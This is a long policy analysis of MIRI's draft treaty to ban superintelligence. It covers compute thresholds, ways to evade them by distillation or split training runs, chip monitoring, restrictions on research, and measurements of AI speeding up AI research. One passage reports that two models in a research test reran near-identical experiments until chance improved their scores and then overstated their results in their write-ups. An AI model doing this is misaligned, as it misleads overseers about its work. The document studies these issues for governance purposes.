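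Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early example described by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's abilities and took about 3 percent of the computation. At that ratio, copying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 10^24. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's computation as well as the copy's. MIRI's definitions don't, although inspectors who read the training data for a run above 10^22 might recognise another model's answers. Distillation is a more serious problem for controlling the spread of existing abilities than for stopping a bid, because a copy usually doesn't surpass the original by much.

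A developer could also divide a run among many small clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a single developer linking its own sites from a project in which many volunteers contribute machines, and warns that both make training harder to detect and shut down. Five unmonitored clusters of 16 chips, working together with no loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year. The 80 chips would cost around $2.5 million at 2025 prices.

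Splitting a training run across small groups of chips would clearly be illegal under MIRI's draft, which treats chips networked to work on one task as a single cluster, but it would be hard to detect. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated such runs and found that a developer could pass even 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware. MIRI calls such costs unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model, and a government could easily afford them.

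### Can defenders repair the measure?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computation is an imperfect measure but say the alternatives are worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that computation correlates with ability, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Tests of ability can't be done as early.

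But *Training Compute Thresholds* and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defend a compute threshold as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look. A treaty ban requires a stronger claim, because banning a harmless model deprives everyone of it, while the developer loses only some time if a regulator examines it.

MIRI's first answer to erosion is to adjust the limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. A country benefiting from a loose limit could therefore let a tighter one expire.

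Governments also could not keep lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters for long. To keep pace with tenfold yearly gains, they would have to cut it from 16 H100s to 1.6 after a year and 0.16 after two. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the treaty would cover ordinary home computers. With threefold gains this would take about four years. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers, which is why the draft also restricts research on better methods. A shortage of chips might also slow the gains a little, since researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025)).

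Under the draft, the technical body may also test new models to check whether the limits are still in the right place. Testing small approved models is probably the best available warning that methods have improved, because a surprisingly able 10^23 model would show that 10^24 had become riskier. These tests wouldn't reveal secret progress, and Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities.

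Chip monitoring can help detect hidden training runs, but only in facilities that governments know about. MIRI researchers have built a program that uses signs such as memory use and power consumption to detect when a chip is training a model, without reading the chip's data. Barnett thinks methods like this need to advance beyond prototypes before they could work against a government trying to evade them.

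### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear inspectors use a number that looks similar. For planning, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which allows for losses in the process. Inspectors can count kilograms or FLOP without waiting for the real concern, a bomb or a superintelligence, to exist.

Kilograms of plutonium are a better measure than computation because the physics behind them doesn't change. At a given density, a sphere of plutonium needs the same mass to sustain a chain reaction as it did in 1945. Designers can use less by compressing it harder, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms, so critics have long said that the IAEA's figure is too high. But after eighty years of weapon design, they disagree with it only by a factor of several. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of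 three every year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000 in ten years.

Nuclear material is also easier to detect after the fact. Inspectors found uranium particles at Iran's undeclared sites more than fifteen years after AMAD stopped. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used for video games, so an inspector who arrives late depends on logs and whatever the developer kept.

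The IAEA's significant quantity is also a target for detection, not a limit on what a state may own. It is the amount of missing material that inspectors should be able to notice in time. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities, which is lawful because the material is under safeguards. The EU's 10^25 threshold is similar in that passing it leads to closer scrutiny. MIRI's 10^24 threshold is a prohibition, and it rests on a much less stable measure than the IAEA's.

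### What crossing a limit shows

A developer that crosses 10^24 FLOP has shown that it had the money, chips and skill for a fairly large run. The model's capability also depends on when and how it was trained, so the FLOP count is useful mainly for comparing models from the same period that use similar methods. Staying under the limit is even weaker evidence about capability, because a developer can also gain capability from distillation or from using more computation each time the model runs.

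The size of a run is even less informative about its purpose. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers wanted a chatbot or a coding assistant to sell. William Foster counted making a component as manufacture only if the component had no use outside a bomb. By that standard, size alone could not make a training run a bid, because large runs have many other uses.

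An *unauthorised* run is more suspicious. A developer would not spend a million dollars on computation by accident, and it could have estimated the total beforehand and asked for permission. Exceeding the limit without asking suggests that the developer either ignored the rule or meant to break it. It may have been hiding a bid for superintelligence, but it may also have been protecting trade secrets or avoiding a slow approval process.

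MIRI's draft settles this doubt by presuming that such a run aims at superintelligence. The ban doesn't depend on this presumption, since it applies to any large run whatever its purpose. But another article lets parties respond to credible evidence of an attempt at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks. With the presumption, a government could try to justify an attack with little more than an estimate of how many operations somebody's chips had done. The EU lets a company contest a presumption that leads only to extra paperwork and safety work, so a presumption that could lead to a military attack should be open to challenge too.

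The size of a training run is better evidence of its purpose when an investigator compares it with the developer's explanation. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do the same when they ask whether a stock of chemicals fits its stated use. If a company says it is building a program to read X-rays but uses 10^26 FLOP, when similar programs take a tiny fraction of that, it needs to explain the difference. A company that says it is building a general assistant is harder to question, because more computation would improve almost any general assistant.

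## Can research be defined as a bid?

MIRI's draft treaty names four fields of AI research that governments would have to restrict, but a committee would have to decide which results in the most important field fall under the restriction. This research is the closest counterpart to warhead design, which William Foster's account of "manufacture" barely covered because a design is not a component. MIRI thinks a treaty on superintelligence must cover research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips, and a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working.

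A limit on computation could also stop working suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could make a lawful training run dangerous with little warning. They also worry that approaches quite unlike today's, such as software modelled on the brain, might need too few chips for any limit on computation to matter.

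### The wording of Article VIII

Article VIII restricts research on two grounds: that it would "materially advance toward ASI", or that it would undermine the checks on compliance. It lists four fields:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed;
- ways of training a model outside monitored facilities, or of evading the training limits;
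- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The list is not exhaustive, and it can extend to methods other than machine learning.

Research Controls, a division of the treaty's technical body, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent Banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list of forbidden help is long because a project can span several countries. For example, a company in one country might hire somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

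The article doesn't specify which of the four fields are banned. MIRI's commentary describes chip design as banned, but under the article itself that depends on how the division classifies it. A government joining on the first day would know which fields were restricted, but not whether it had to stop work in them or only monitor it.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

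Every party would have a representative in Research Controls, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change them. Changes would follow the same procedure as changes to the training limits, so the United States and China could each veto them.

### Precedents for restricting ideas

The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless a government commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Article VIII instead makes research lawful unless it falls into a restricted category. The draft is closer to the 1946 rule only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, where developers may use only techniques on an approved list.

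Nobody knows whether the American rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing AI research would face the same challenge and would probably be harder to defend, because AI methods have many ordinary commercial uses.

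Scher and colleagues also cite American controls on cryptography. Agencies have put secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents, and export rules treated encryption as a military item until 1996. This is a mixed precedent, since strong encryption spread around the world anyway. The 1975 Asilomar conference is more encouraging. Biologists there agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some DNA experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. But they were a small community who took the danger seriously, while AI researchers disagree about the danger and their employers have a lot of money at stake.

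### Three invented projects

Suppose a small laboratory discovers a method that halves the computation needed to train a language model. Whether the draft restricts this method depends mostly on the meaning of "dramatically". If the computation needed falls threefold each year, halving it equals about seven and a half months of normal progress, which a committee could reasonably call routine. But four such methods together would cut the computation to a sixteenth. The item on chip design has no similar qualifier, so it covers a chip that is 5 percent more efficient. The draft therefore restricts a small gain in hardware but might allow a much larger one in software.

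The laboratory might also say that it developed the method for one application. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, and a committee reading the paper then could have mistaken the transformer for only a better translation tool. The draft is clearer about *using* the new method, because no developer could use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approved it.

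A company might build an AI agent that designs, runs and analyses AI experiments. If the agent is an existing model with instructions and ordinary software around it, building it required no new training, so it doesn't fit the item on training methods. MIRI argues in its commentary that a ban should also cover advances in how people run finished models, but the list doesn't include them. The committee could still restrict the agent on the general ground that it advances towards superintelligence. The committee would then have to look at the experiments, since the same agent could tune a program for reading X-rays or search for better training methods.

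The last project is a study of a model's inner workings, called interpretability. None of the four fields covers it, so it is probably lawful, although the exemption for applications doesn't cover it either. The case is harder if the study turns up something useful. Researchers might find that a third of a model contributes almost nothing, which developers could use to build a cheaper one. Something similar happened in 2022, when Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed an alternative to the transformer with the help of a simple copying test from interpretability research. Under the draft, a team that made such a discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel, and could not publish it if the committee classed it as banned.

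Online critics of the draft have suggested sharper tests. The treaty could require researchers to name a specific task in advance, or it could ban any system that works well when somebody copies it into another field. The copying test seems more useful because an inspector could run it. But it would come after the discovery, and inspectors would have to build the dangerous version to find out whether it worked.

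### Checking what people are working on

Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. For international checks, the draft suggests but doesn't require that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where those people now work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Another article protects whistleblowers, who would be free to ignore confidentiality agreements and could get asylum along with their families.

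These methods are practical only if few people are critical to the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Many would lose their jobs under the treaty, so paying them might help as much as punishment. A centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research for a similar reason.

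Critics object that ideas leave no physical trace, since a training method, unlike uranium, can fit in one person's head. MIRI replies that somebody eventually has to test the idea and use it. A large secret project would need many researchers and chips, which a determined intelligence agency would probably notice. Inspectors would also read the code for permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, and an unfamiliar technique there would be evidence of restricted research.

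That would catch a careless developer, but a careful one would keep the new method out of any run it had to declare. Inspectors would also struggle to recognize improvements to training data, which the draft counts as a method, because every data set is different and a better one may contain no visible invention. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

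The checks also depend on people doing the research. Officials can't interview an AI agent about its previous jobs or offer it asylum. It may leave detailed logs, but inspectors would have to find them among the records of everything else the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

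### Automated AI research as the line

Some groups, including MIRI and ControlAI, want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because an AI that could do this research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. It would also probably arrive before a system that beats humans at everything, so governments would have some time to act. AI companies also use versions of the automated-research threshold in their safety policies.

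But automation is gradual, and "automate" could refer to how much of the work AI does, how much it speeds the work up, or whether it can do the work without people. By late 2026 researchers had measured all three, with conflicting results.

#### How much of the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

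A share like this is hard to turn into a legal limit, because who leads a project is a matter of judgement and the easiest quarter of a company's work may matter much less than the hardest tenth. Epoch AI has tried to be more specific by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. An inspector could use such a list but would still have to decide which tasks were essential.

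Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly, by checking whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test may overstate Claude's judgement, because the human was most likely to have chosen badly at those difficult points.

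#### How much faster

The best outside measurement of speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark results.

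According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

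Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

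Any treaty limit between 1.1 and 2.9 would leave room to argue about whether Anthropic had crossed it. A smaller version of this argument has already happened. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

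Measuring how much faster individual employees work doesn't reliably show how much faster research is progressing overall. METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them (METR 2026). Experts also disagree about how individual speed translates into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress from faster individual work would take productivity gains about ten times larger than it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

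Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon also listed Google's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

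Both accounts could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, perhaps because each further gain is harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely. Either way, a government that relied on the report and one that relied on the interview could reach opposite conclusions about the company.

#### Whether AI can do it alone

Tests of independent research give the most reason to be sceptical of AI's research ability. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a better method of post-training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's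 gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human invention, even though they had probably learned about it in training. The test covered only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across the field. It suggests that inspectors shouldn't rely on a model's own account of its research.

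Other tests have given similar results so far. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In the study behind it, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that in November 2026 five models fell below the target on a new set of 25 research challenges that gave agents twelve hours each. The gap may not last, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

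If the line is AI that does research by itself, nobody had clearly crossed it by December 2026, but if the line is a large speed-up in research, Anthropic may have crossed it already. Fully automated research is easier to recognise but gives less warning, because AI can greatly accelerate research while people still direct it. An earlier line based on speed would be better suited to triggering inspections than to criminal punishment, since the measurements are so uncertain and the companies hold most of the data.

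These findings may also require changes to MIRI's draft. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft could focus on training and let people keep using old models. If METR is roughly right, that judgment has become doubtful for the best models of 2026, and a treaty that allowed their use would need to monitor it more closely.

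### Policing science

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary here, can be fairly narrow, and would do negligible damage outside AI. They note that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that a researcher's own government could observe interviews to prevent abuse.

The promise that the restrictions would be narrow is fairly convincing for the few hundred people at the centre of the field, but much less so for chips. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips. A ban on advances in making "AI-relevant" chips could therefore slow progress in ordinary electronics too. Conferences would also change, since the biggest draw around 70,000 people to share the kind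 of results the treaty might forbid them to publish.

Safety research is harder to deal with, because MIRI wants more of it. The draft lets the technical body authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. Another version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets governments fund research on interpretability and alignment (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend). But Article VIII has no general exemption for safety work. Such an exemption would be easy to abuse, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a test of dangerous abilities shows developers what to train for.

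The hardest case is an AI agent that does safety research. Some companies hope to automate alignment research, and an agent capable of this could probably also help build more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues call relying on such a plan an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. They would rather have people do the work, even if it takes decades.

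That position is consistent, but ending the treaty depends on the same research. One condition MIRI suggests for lifting the ban is a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems. Researchers can't build that record if the committee bans most experiments that might also improve a model. A better rule would let safety teams study existing models freely and require approval only when they train new ones or discover something that would make training cheaper. The committee would still have to judge those discoveries one at a time, but most interpretability work could go ahead without waiting for approval.

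## Do declared goals count as evidence of a bid?

Iran always denied wanting a bomb, so investigators had to infer AMAD's purpose from documents, equipment and purchases. Several AI developers, by contrast, have announced that they want to build superintelligence. Under a purpose test, these announcements would be useful evidence, but they would not amount to a violation by themselves, because developers use "superintelligence" to mean anything from a machine that outthinks all of humanity to an assistant in a pair of glasses.

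Incentives explain much of the contrast. Iran had promised in the NPT not to acquire a bomb, so admitting that it sought one would have done it serious harm. No law forbade superintelligence when the developers announced their aims, and a grand ambition helped them attract money and staff. A ban would reverse that incentive, so fewer such statements would probably be available as evidence afterwards.

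### Four kinds of statement

A declared goal can be marketing, a research aim, a funded plan with milestones, or a state directive.

Meta's public statements are the closest to marketing. On 30 July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He promised everyone a personal version that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, probably through devices such as glasses. Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term", and in this letter it could mean little more than a very good assistant.

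Zuckerberg had been more direct with Meta's staff a month earlier. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he moved the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". The memo is better evidence than the letter because a company is unlikely to reorganise just for publicity. Still, an executive who writes to thousands of employees must expect the memo to leak, so he may have written it partly for the public.

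Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has the clearest research aim. On its website, the company described itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Meta can say a large training run is for its apps, but a company with no other product has no such explanation. Sam Altman made a similar claim about OpenAI, which he runs and which has many products. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company".

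Microsoft and Alibaba have also adopted the word. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that serves people and stays within limits. Two months earlier Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person, was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

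OpenAI has gone further and published a plan with dates. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman warned that the company might fail completely, but an investigator can still check the plan against spending, chips and staff, which should all move toward the milestones.

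Spending can also show that a company is acting on its declared goal. Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in one case reportedly a billion, according to VentureBeat. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud computing and AI over three years. Meta's hiring is probably the stronger evidence, because Alibaba can rent its data centres to ordinary customers, while building an assistant for smart glasses rarely requires paying a researcher a billion dollars.

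Government statements are easy to misread because they often concern leadership in AI, not superintelligence. In November 2024, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was asking for superintelligence by most definitions in the proposed bans.

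An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Neither order required anyone to build superintelligence. China's State Council likewise set a goal in 2017 of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

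Whether the January order describes a bid depends on which norm applies. Under a ban on superintelligence, the order is weak evidence of a bid, because a country can dominate a market with lawful products. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted sabotage against any state that made a bid for "AI dominance", and a rival that wanted to justify sabotage could cite official American policy, which uses almost the same words.

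### How the wording has changed

OpenAI's wording has changed several times since Altman called it a superintelligence research company. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentioned superintelligence mainly as something "a small handful of companies" might control. The company's own goal was now to spread "truly general AI" as widely as possible. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone. It did not use the word superintelligence. It also softened the milestone for March 2028, saying that AI "may" then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside people.

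The word soon came back. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Altman still expected superintelligent AI to be "hugely positive". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people. They added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

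OpenAI may have changed its plans over these eighteen months, or it may have been addressing different audiences. The November post is best read as a conditional aim, since OpenAI still wanted to build superintelligence if it could keep the system under control. A ban with no exception for controllable systems would forbid that.

Formal documents don't settle the matter either. Willison, a programmer, traced OpenAI's mission statement through its tax filings for 2016 to 2024. The statement changed six times in nine years and lost the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Euronews (2026) found that the company's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 ones did. Safe Superintelligence has wavered too. In a November 2025 interview, its head, Ilya Sutskever, said it might release AI gradually instead of going straight to superintelligence.

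The US government made the biggest change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and "Super Intelligence" became the preferred term in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Croxton pointed out that the phrase was already a term of art (*'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

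An American official who announces a "super intelligence" project may now be describing an ordinary AI product, such as a chatbot for tax questions. A few days after signing the order, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). An analyst in Beijing could easily take that name for a project to build superintelligence, although under the new vocabulary it may mean only an AI task force.

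### What the words would prove

A declared goal is evidence of purpose, which the Foster criteria rely on, but it still has to be paired with an activity. Meta's letter doesn't make every Meta training run a bid, because the company also trains models to rank advertisements and translate posts. An accuser would have to connect the stated aim to a particular project, for instance by citing a budget that assigns the project's chips to the superintelligence team.

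The accuser would also have to show that the speaker used "superintelligence" in the treaty's sense. Wu uses the word for a self-improving system and Zuckerberg for a friendly assistant, and only Wu's system clearly resembles what MIRI wants to ban. OpenAI's June plan doesn't use the word, but it is stronger evidence than Meta's letter because its goal is the automated AI research that MIRI and ControlAI want to prevent.

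Under MIRI's draft, a declared goal would matter most when a government adopts it. A party may not "seek to develop" superintelligence, so a head of state who ordered a national project to build it would come close to admitting a violation. A company's declaration would count against its government only through the government's duty to police companies. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories have a "stated goal" of surpassing people at all cognitive tasks, but they do so to argue that a treaty is urgent, not to accuse anyone.

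Statements can also show what a developer knew. Scher and colleagues cite a 2015 remark by Altman that superintelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". ControlAI's bill would punish people who recklessly risk developing superintelligence, and recklessness usually means taking a known risk. A developer who had warned of extinction could hardly claim ignorance. But this could make executives who discuss the danger easier to convict than those who dismiss it, which would be perverse.

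### Salehi's car parts

The nearest nuclear equivalent is a television interview on 12 February 2024 with Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Salehi said Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". He compared a bomb to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. "You're asking if we've made the gearbox, I say yes," he said, as quoted by Levite and Dalton. He said Iran had made the engine too, "but each one serves its own purpose".

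Salehi claimed that Iran could make the parts of a bomb but denied that they were meant for one, whereas AI developers say they aim to build superintelligence but have not yet built it. If any part in his car analogy had no other use, Iran had made what Foster called a component relevant only to a bomb. But Salehi said that each part had its own use, which is the ordinary dual-use defence, and he didn't identify any of the parts. His remark is therefore poor evidence of a violation, though it is a good reason to ask what Iran had built.

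Within days of the interview, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told a conference in Dubai that a senior Iranian figure had said the country had everything, but disassembled. Grossi asked Iran to tell him what it had. He did not accuse Iran of breaking the NPT on the basis of the interview.

Levite and Dalton suggest that a public claim to possess all the ingredients of a bomb could itself mark a move beyond the threshold. That seems too strong as a general rule, because they also describe several reasons for leaders to exaggerate. A state can use its supposed closeness to a bomb to deter enemies, win concessions or satisfy hawks at home. After Iraq had given up its banned weapons, Saddam Hussein let Iran go on suspecting that it still had them. AI executives have similar reasons to exaggerate when they are raising money.

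### The case for counting them, and the cost

Admissions are useful because people rarely invent evidence against themselves, and courts rely on this. In 1993 the US Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* that the First Amendment does not prevent prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove intent. A treaty could likewise let investigators consider what a developer said about a suspicious project without punishing anyone for wanting superintelligence.

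Declared goals are most convincing when a company also commits money and staff to them. An executive can explain away a blog post as enthusiasm, but it is harder to explain away a blog post together with a dated plan, a large budget and a team hired for the purpose. Investigators who ignored this evidence would have to guess at intentions the company had already written down.

But public statements can mislead, because at present a company loses almost nothing by calling its next assistant superintelligence and may gain a higher share price. Private remarks can mislead as well. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning its rivals' AI chips. Altman was describing an option under discussion,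 but an investigator who found that phrase alone in somebody's notes might take it for a plan to attack rivals.

A more serious problem is that developers would stop declaring their goals if those declarations were held against them. Meta could easily take the word "superintelligence" out of its laboratory's name. Other developers already use different terms. DeepSeek describes its aim as AGI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred "powerful AI". If saying "superintelligence" became dangerous, careful companies would drop the word, and governments would lose some of their best early information, including OpenAI's dated milestones. The rule would not affect a secret military project, which would never have announced its goal.

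The NPT partly solves the problem of new labels by banning nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". India, which never joined the treaty, called its 1974 bomb peaceful, but a member can't escape the ban that way. A norm on superintelligence could likewise describe the forbidden abilities, whatever a developer calls the system. That would prevent evasion by relabelling, but it wouldn't solve the problem of developers who don't declare a goal at all.

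### When a declaration should shift the burden

A declaration should oblige a developer to explain itself when three conditions are met. First, someone with authority over the project made the declaration or approved a budget based on it. Second, the declaration describes abilities that the norm covers, whatever words it uses. Third, the developer is doing something that the declared aim would explain, such as a very large training run or restricted research. A declaration made before the norm took effect should count only if the developer still acts on it, because the aim was lawful at the time.

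Suppose a company has published a plan to automate AI research and then asks to train a large model for customer service. An inspector could reasonably ask for the product plan, the tests the model has to pass and the names of the teams that will use it. Tests of how well the model designs training experiments would contradict the company's explanation, while tests of how well it handles refunds would make the published research plan matter much less. The inspector should ask before training starts, as Section T required for detonation systems.

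If the developer's explanation fails, that would justify closer inspection or a halt to the run, but whether the developer committed a violation should still depend on what it did. A declaration would therefore carry much less weight than an unauthorised training run does under MIRI's draft.

To protect candour, inspectors should ask every developer with comparable chips and staff the same questions, whether or not it has announced a goal. A declaration would then mostly affect who gets asked first. Developers could also be required to file a signed statement of their aims each year, with penalties for lying but none for an ambitious answer. Writing "superintelligence" on the form would lead to more questions, but a company that wrote "customer service" while building an automated researcher would have committed an offence that investigators could prove from its own files.

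## Who would decide, and on what proof?

No institution is responsible for deciding whether a country has broken Article II of the NPT. Governments reach their own conclusions, the IAEA's Board rules on safeguards compliance, the UN Security Council can act against a threat to peace if no permanent member vetoes it, and occasionally one state attacks another. All of this happened to Iran in 2025 and 2026, but no institution settled whether it was acquiring a bomb. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would work much faster. But under it, the United States and China could each block an inspection, and a government could use force without anyone's prior approval.

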